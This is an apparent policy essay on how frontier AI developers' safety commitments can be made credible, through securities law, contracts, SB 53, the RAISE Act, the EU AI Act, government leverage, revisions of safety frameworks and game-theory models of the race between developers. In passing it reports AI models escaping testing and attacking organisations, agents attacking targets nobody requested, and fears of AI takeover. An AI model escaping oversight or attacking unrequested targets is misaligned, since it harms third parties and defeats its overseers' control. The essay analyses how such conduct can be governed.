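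For a company's first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order governing future conduct but no fine. A company that breaks such an order can face very large penalties. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order, at little cost, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

State attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer laws, and many can seek penalties for a first offence. In its complaint against OpenAI, California cites the company's assurances about its tests and seeks civil penalties and an injunction.

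### A statement to investors

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, so many more people can now sue over what it tells investors. In most cases they would have to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that a reasonable investor would have thought it important, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. People who bought shares in the initial offering don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness if the error was in the registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers.

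Investors could recover large sums. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put Anthropic's value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. A 1% fall from there would reduce that value by $17.5 billion. Only investors who bought while the false statement was inflating the price could recover anything, but if they recovered even 2% of the $17.5 billion ($350 million), Anthropic would lose more than it gained by launching early.

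Securities law protects investors, though, and their interests can differ from the public's. If the company releases the model without Y and its shares rise with sales, shareholders have no loss to claim for, however dangerous the model is. A company can also warn investors that it may change its safety policies at any time. American law protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, although not those made in an initial public offering.

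### A contract or a charter

A company could make the same promise to a specific party, such as an insurer, a cloud provider or a non-profit evaluator. That party could sue over a release without Y, whether or not the company had been sincere.

Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the other party for its own loss. An evaluator loses almost nothing when a company releases a dangerous model, so they would do little to deter the release. The two sides can fix a sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion to any loss the two sides could have expected. A court might therefore refuse to enforce the $225 million deposit that would deter the breach in the example. A legislature could solve this problem by requiring the deposit by statute. Under a private contract, the other party might do better to ask a judge to stop the release,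 but it would have to learn of the plan in time.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a company as large as Anthropic they must hold at least $2 million in shares. Courts also give directors wide discretion in balancing these interests. Directors who released the model without Y could say that they had considered the danger and judged the benefits greater.

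A charter would be much stronger if it contained the sample promise itself, because the directors could not remove it without a shareholder vote. OpenAI accepted something in between when it restructured in October 2025. Its agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware lets a safety committee of its non-profit parent halt a release, even of a model within the company's thresholds. This gives named people the power to stop a release but doesn't oblige them to use it.

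### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

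The law requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that includes the sample promise in its framework is therefore legally bound to keep it. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show that the model was above X and that the company released it without Y, but not that anyone was harmed. The penalty is up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

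The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. A company that released the model without Y and then announced that it had followed its policy would probably have committed two violations, one for the release and one for the announcement.

The law lets the company decide what to promise. A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but the law sets no level for any of them. A company that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" may well comply. The company can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could apparently drop the condition about Y, release the model the next day and publish the justification four weeks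 later.

SB 53 does more to expose breaches than to punish them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, which the Hugging Face hack did not. The hack might still qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

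The law also helps whistleblowers, because it makes a breach of the framework illegal. A company may not punish a safety employee who reports a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections apply only to staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, and they don't cover reports to outside evaluators like METR.

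Under AGORA's text, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a model without Y by a fixed date, the state might be unable to enforce the promise.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's, including the revenue and computing thresholds and the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main differences are a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office within the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office can also penalize a company $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership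 statement. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature sharply cut the act's original penalties of $10 million and $30 million before the law applied to anyone.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, large-scale dangers to health, safety, security or society). The duty has applied since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand documents, test models, order safety measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

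Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the most prominent company that hasn't (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the Commission's AI Office.

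The sample promise fits easily into the code. A signatory's framework must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards needed at each, so X could be a tier and Y one of its safeguards. The signatory must assess a model fully before putting it on the market and, if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories also commit to basing the decision whether to proceed on this assessment. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them and show the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

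At least once a year after a model goes on sale, a signatory must also review whether it has followed its framework, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. The developer in the example would have to record that it released the model without Y, or falsify the review. Lying to the Commission when asked would be a separate offence.

Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. The grounds for a fine listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* include "intentionally or negligently" infringing the Act. The Commission could use the broken promise as evidence that the company had failed to reduce the risk, but the company could answer that another safeguard reduced it just as well. A company could also follow the code and still infringe the Act, since following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take the company's commitments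 under the code into account.

When the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, the company can offer a commitment to deal with it, and the Commission can make that commitment legally binding. Christoph compares this to competition cases, where companies promise to change their behaviour in return for the investigation ending. If the sample promise took this form, the company could no longer drop it by editing a web page. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model.

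Enforcement has begun but has not yet led to a fine. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking leading developers about security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

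In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission as saying only that it was studying their replies.

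These cases may fail because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The developer in the example couldn't use this defence because it put its model on sale, but a company that broke a promise about internal deployment might be able to.

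### Whether the fines would change a decision

A profit-seeking company keeps its promise if p(F + R) ≥ G, where p is the chance of detection and proof, F the fine, R the loss of custom and reputation and G the gain from the breach. If p is 0.9 and R is zero, the largest possible fines would deter a developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover from these gains:

| Law | Largest fine | Largest gain it deters |
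|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $2.7 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $1.35 billion |

The two state fines would not change a large developer's decision. With $200 million at stake, customers and investors would have to inflict about $221 million in losses on top of the SB 53 fine to change it. Because the law doesn't define a single violation, a court might count several, but it would have to find 223 for the fines alone to be enough.

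The EU's maximum fine would be enough to deter a developer even if the Commission had only a 14% chance of proving its case. But fines must be proportionate, and a first offender may be fined much less. A fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, would be smaller than the developer's gain even if the developer were certain to pay it. Losing the European market would cost the developer more. If it makes $10 billion a year there, each week without the product costs it about $190 million.

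The state laws can still help by raising p. If mandatory reports and protected whistleblowers raise p from 0.1 to 0.5, the losses needed to deter the breach fall from $2 billion to $400 million. The laws may also raise R, because customers and investors will find it harder to dismiss a court's finding than a journalist's accusation.

### Government leverage without a statute

The US government has no general law requiring approval of AI models, but it can influence a release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had set 90 days. The order has the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". It led to the security review that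 opened in August.

A company that ignores the order breaks no law. Writing for the Atlantic Council in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), Tess deBlanc-Knowles points out that the order depends on companies' goodwill, and that a company could easily rush a model to market rather than wait. The benchmarks are classified, so outsiders wouldn't know whether a model had passed them.

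On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

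This account of the pressure on companies seems right. Export-control law carries heavy penalties, including prison for deliberate violations, and a frontier model sold online has customers all over the world. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for nineteen days will probably think hard before refusing a "voluntary" review. EY reports that opponents of the order had worried about this kind of risk for companies that stay out.

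But ordinary licensing has a published standard, an application and a decision that the applicant can challenge. Outsiders have none of these here, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. The government might block a model that lacked Y, but it might equally approve that model, or block a safe one for political reasons. So the government's leverage gives outsiders little reason to expect the company to keep this particular promise, though it may well make companies more careful.

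### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had three major proposals in hand in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would make enforceable:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block the model in the example if it judged the model dangerous, but the company would still choose X and Y.
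- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator could presumably refuse approval until Y was ready, and it wouldn't matter whether the company had ever promised Y.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company like Hugging Face could then seek compensation from the developer whose agents attacked it. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

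The third proposal would change the calculation most, because government staff inside the company would raise p and liability would raise F in proportion to the harm. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and liability works poorly for the worst disasters because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

A separate draft from two House members, released in June, would require outside audits and protect whistleblowers. It would also bar states for three years from regulating model development, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose much of their force while the federal rules were still new.

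None of these is law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses and has to start again. The prospects may improve after that. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The president could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Whether only law can make a promise credible

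Ayobami (2025) argues in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that safety frameworks need the force of law. Because companies set their own thresholds, one might hold back a model that another would release. If only the careful companies slow down, they lose business and may eventually stop being careful.

Ayobami's precedent is the stress test for American banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks wrote their own scenarios to test whether they could survive a downturn. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, from mild to severe, though banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses. Ayobami wants regulators to do the same for AI by listing tasks that place a model at each level of risk. At the third of his four levels, a company would have to apply suitable safeguards or not release the model. In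 effect, the regulator would write both X and the rule against release into law.

This is a good argument for common thresholds, but it doesn't show that only law can make a promise credible. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although no clear rule required it to. Even under SB 53, nearly all of the deterrent comes from customers and investors. Law seems hardest to replace for promises that would cost billions to keep, because few companies would lose that much business over a missing safeguard, and hardly any would agree by contract to pay that much.

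Critics reply that law is slow, and the record supports them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra between June and September 2026. Enforcement takes longer still. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and fined it two years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the AI Office five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

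A late fine can still deter, particularly if it grows with the company. In EU competition cases, the maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, a developer whose sales triple during the case will face triple the maximum fine. The delay matters much more if the release causes a catastrophe in the meantime, so the power to stop a release is worth more than the power to punish one. Among the laws already in force, only the EU's gives a regulator a clear power to take an unsafe model off the market.

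SB 53 requires a company to follow its own current framework, so the rules can change with the science without waiting for legislators to rewrite the law. The drawback is that the company decides what those rules are.

Law can also lock in a weak standard. California's governor vetoed the stricter bill before signing SB 53, and New York cut its fines by 90% to bring them closer to California's. Once two large states have settled on fines of $1 million, a third will probably find it harder to ask for $100 million. The 10²⁶ threshold could also become outdated if better methods produce dangerous models with less computation. California's technology department must recommend updates to such definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. The EU's code avoids part of the problem by requiring frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", a standard that rises as the best companies improve.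 But the term is vague, and lawyers will argue about what counted as state of the art when a model was released.

The most worrying objection to making promises legally binding is that companies will promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that promises never to release a model above X without Y can break the law by doing so, while a rival that promises only to "take account of" the risk can legally release the same model. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its firm promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because a $1 million fine is trivial for a company that size and Anthropic gave its rivals' conduct as the reason. With fines in the billions, the incentive to write vague promises would be much stronger.

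Legislators can limit this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, including at least one measurable threshold and a stated consequence for crossing it. The EU's code partly does this for the companies that sign it, but Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that its most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. California could add such a minimum to SB 53 without choosing the threshold itself. A company could still set its threshold too high, but it would have to publish a number that critics could attack.

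## Promises that can be revised or that depend on rivals

A company that publishes a threshold needs a way to change it as tests improve. But the promise doesn't constrain the company if it can change the threshold on the day a model crosses it.

Anthropic's experience with biology shows why some revision is unavoidable. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that its models posed little biological risk, because they passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

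### What the three companies changed

By early December 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy and Google DeepMind four. OpenAI had been rewriting its second version since August. The table pairs each of the main changes up to February 2026 with a model release from around the same time.

| Date | Change | Nearby release | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between rounds of tests instead of three | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Rushed tests are worse tests |
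| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops requiring tests for political disinformation and adds a clause about rivals | o3, the next day | For the clause, "shifts in the frontier landscape" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its new security standard must stop | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | It called the revision minor |
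| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds new kinds of risk, including manipulation | Gemini 3, eight weeks later | To stay ahead of emerging risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and starts publishing regular risk reports | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month | Competition, politics and inconclusive tests |

The change about insiders is the most troubling of the small ones. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in a footnote just before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. A company that can't yet meet a standard has a reason to narrow it, though nobody has shown that this was Anthropic's reason.

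The October 2024 change is easier to defend. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and said the extra days had improved them. Few companies would have volunteered such a small lapse. But Anthropic responded by doubling the limit to six months, so outsiders might reasonably expect it to loosen other limits when they become inconvenient.

Google DeepMind's latest revision, by contrast, made its framework stricter. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in April 2026 the company began assessing some risks before they reach its critical thresholds. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

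Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, while it was still deciding whether the model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a model at that level. OpenAI made its practices stricter during the review, with stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, but nothing in the timing would have prevented it from making them looser.

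### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic originally said that its system of safety levels "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. When the company dropped this commitment in February 2026, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

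Anthropic also argued that some of its future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

This is a good reason not to promise the safeguards. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because a company can stop training even if it cannot build the safeguards. The argument for dropping the pause therefore depends mostly on rivals. GovAI summarises it as a fear that Anthropic would fall behind and that this would be bad for safety. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

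Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Defenders reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar rules. The defenders are right about the wording. But Anthropic had already benefited from the promise, which it says encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It then withdrew the promise, in its words, "before we reach these higher levels". Announcing the change early was more honest than waiting for a model to cross a threshold, though it also followed the pattern of Kydland and Prescott's example of the government and the flood plain.

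In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. In February, for example, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to find jailbreaks in its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. It recorded the goal as met in October, and readers can compare that result with the original wording and deadline. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and it would have had no obligation to anyone if it had missed.

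### Clauses about a careless rival

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

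There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a company that refuses the same request may protect nobody. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each model that escapes its operators is a new danger, whatever other models do.

The conditions also allow large reductions in safeguards. If a rival's model refused 20% of requests for help with a weapon and OpenAI's refused 99%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the people it had stopped refusing could use the rival's model anyway. The least careful developer would then strongly influence everyone else's standards.

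Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy also depends on rivals, because the company promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead. OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to monitor, because the company has to announce when it is using the clause. The clause would be better still if an outside evaluator had to confirm that the rival's model was dangerous, and if the old requirements returned once the rival fixed the model.

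### Ways to allow revision

The developer in the earlier example could gain $200 million by releasing a model above threshold X three months before safeguard Y is ready. This time, it considers deleting its promise before releasing the model.

A developer that only has to publish its reasons for changing a commitment will probably make the change, since writing a justification takes almost no effort. California's SB 53 requires little more. Published reasons are still worth requiring, especially with a marked-up copy that shows every altered word, because few readers would otherwise notice a change to a footnote. Anthropic has provided such a copy for each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 3.0.

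A 90-day notice period would remove the developer's gain, because waiting for the promise to lapse would take as long as finishing Y. If Y needed a year, though, the developer could still save nine months. It could also give notice during training, before anyone had tested the model.

To prevent this, a company could promise never to loosen a rule for a model already in training or under review. The rules in force when training began would apply until release, while stricter rules could take effect at once. This would have kept the insider change from applying to Claude Opus 4. But the company would have to follow a rule even after discovering it was mistaken, for instance because a test flagged harmless models as dangerous.

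If a rule proves faulty, an outside evaluator, regulator or independent trust could review the evidence and release the company from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, might fill this role. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. A veto over looser rules would go much further than these powers, which concern who checks the company's reasoning. A company may fear that an outsider with a veto would block sensible changes, but it could limit the veto to changes that loosen a safeguard.

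These methods work best together. A developer could tighten its rules at any time but loosen them only after giving 90 days' notice and publishing its reasons. It would need outside consent to apply the looser rules to a model already in training. Changes to this procedure would have to follow the same steps, or the developer could remove the notice period immediately. If the developer wrote all this into its framework, SB 53 would require it to comply, though the fine for a breach is small.

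### The competitive problem

Anthropic gave its rivals as the reason for changing its policy, and making revision slower doesn't remove that reason. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back dangerous models until the safeguards are ready. In each pair of numbers below, the first is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
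|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. Whatever B does, A does better by breaking its promise, and the same is true of B. Both therefore break their promises and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

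A developer gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that its rival will keep its own, so trust doesn't help here. A penalty above 1 does help. With a penalty of 1.5, breaking its promise would give A 2.5 if B keeps its promise and −0.5 if B doesn't, so A would do better to keep its promise in both cases. If A had only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

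Repetition can take the place of a penalty. Suppose the two developers face the same choice with every new model, and each will stop cooperating for good once the other breaks its promise. If A breaks its promise, it gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if A values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This deterrent works only if B would discover the breach and A doesn't expect one breakthrough to win the whole race.

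Now suppose that breaking the promise alone is worth only 2, perhaps because an unsafe release would frighten customers or cause an accident:

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to keep its promise, A now does best by keeping its own. Neither needs the threat of a penalty, but each needs assurance that the other will keep its promise, so this is called an assurance game. If q is the chance that B keeps its promise, A gets 3q on average by keeping its own and 1 + q by breaking it, so keeping it is better if q is above one half.

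Enough confidence in rivals may be hard to reach with four leading developers. If A thinks each of its three rivals has an independent 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all three do is only about 51%. A also needs more confidence if falling behind would be a disaster. If A's payoff for being the only company to keep its promise were −5 instead of 0, it would need to be about 86% sure that B would keep its promise too.

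### Which game fits AI development

The answer probably depends on how much a developer loses by keeping its promise. Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay suggests that a developer could gain a lot by being the only one to break the promise. Yet Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals, and Nolan reports that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company with the payoffs in either table would not do this if it expected its rivals to race on. Either a short delay sets a company back less than Amodei suggests, or Anthropic's leaders care about more than the company's profit.

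The assurance game seems to be a better fit for short delays and shared testing standards. A pause of a year or two looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that kept working while the others paused could take most of the market.

Whether a company keeps its promise also depends on how dangerous its executives think an unsafe model would be. An executive who thinks such a model could cause a catastrophe will see little advantage in releasing one first, while an executive who doubts this may see a large advantage. If A's executives fear a catastrophe and B's doubt the danger, B will break its promise whatever A does. A will expect this and break its own promise too, so one sceptical company can undo an agreement that all the others want.

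Amodei describes what he calls a "race to the top" as a way to change the payoffs without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible for cheap practices, but a few lost recruits won't outweigh billions in sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by leading it, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate".

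### The September 2026 proposals to slow down

In September, the leaders of the biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in response to an essay by Amodei. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

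Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
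2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

In terms of the payoff tables, the evaluators can't punish anyone, but they can provide assurance by telling each company whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

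According to the Associated Press, Altman agreed that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later called for collective action by developers together with government measures that "shift incentives", and promised concrete proposals soon.

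By November Amodei was proposing that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait he proposed for everyone. This is consistent with how a company worried about its rivals would behave, accepting a short delay alone but a longer one only if others must wait too.

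### Distrust of the companies

Many people doubted the motives behind these proposals. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley had repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Anthropic was also about to seek a valuation of around $2 trillion while warning that its product might be catastrophic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and objects to trusting him with so much power.

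A proposal can be right even if it benefits whoever makes it. But suspicion of self-interest is a good reason to judge the terms, particularly whether they restrain the leader at least as much as its followers. A limit on how fast the most advanced models improve would do that, while a costly licence for every new developer would restrain followers more than the leader.

Distrust extends to the evaluators. Critics told Olson that METR has too many financial and personal ties to Anthropic for competitors to accept it. This is a serious problem in an assurance game, because an evaluator can't reassure a side that distrusts it.

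### Competition with China

A slowdown in the United States might let Chinese developers catch up. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" at present. Olson says businesses using cheap Chinese models might revolt if a slowdown led to restrictions on those models.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint testing before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a full pause. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to treaties that capped missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. If he is right, a modest speed limit would be an assurance game even between the two governments,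 although each would need a way to check the other.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that delays of a few weeks would not end America's lead, because the quality of a large model depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and America has much more of that than China. The argument gets weaker as the delay gets longer, and a thief who copies the weights of an American model needs very little computing power to catch up.

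The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be useful for any later agreement, though it falls far short of a limit on the pace of AI development.

### Antitrust law

American developers also face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to delay releases looks much like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually treat harshly. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

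On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed, since competitors may lawfully reach the same decision independently. Executives often respond quickly to a rival's public proposal, so four endorsements within nine hours may not be evidence of an agreement, even though they look coordinated.

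If the subscribers proved an agreement, the companies could not count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

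Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told Amodei that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call Amodei's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

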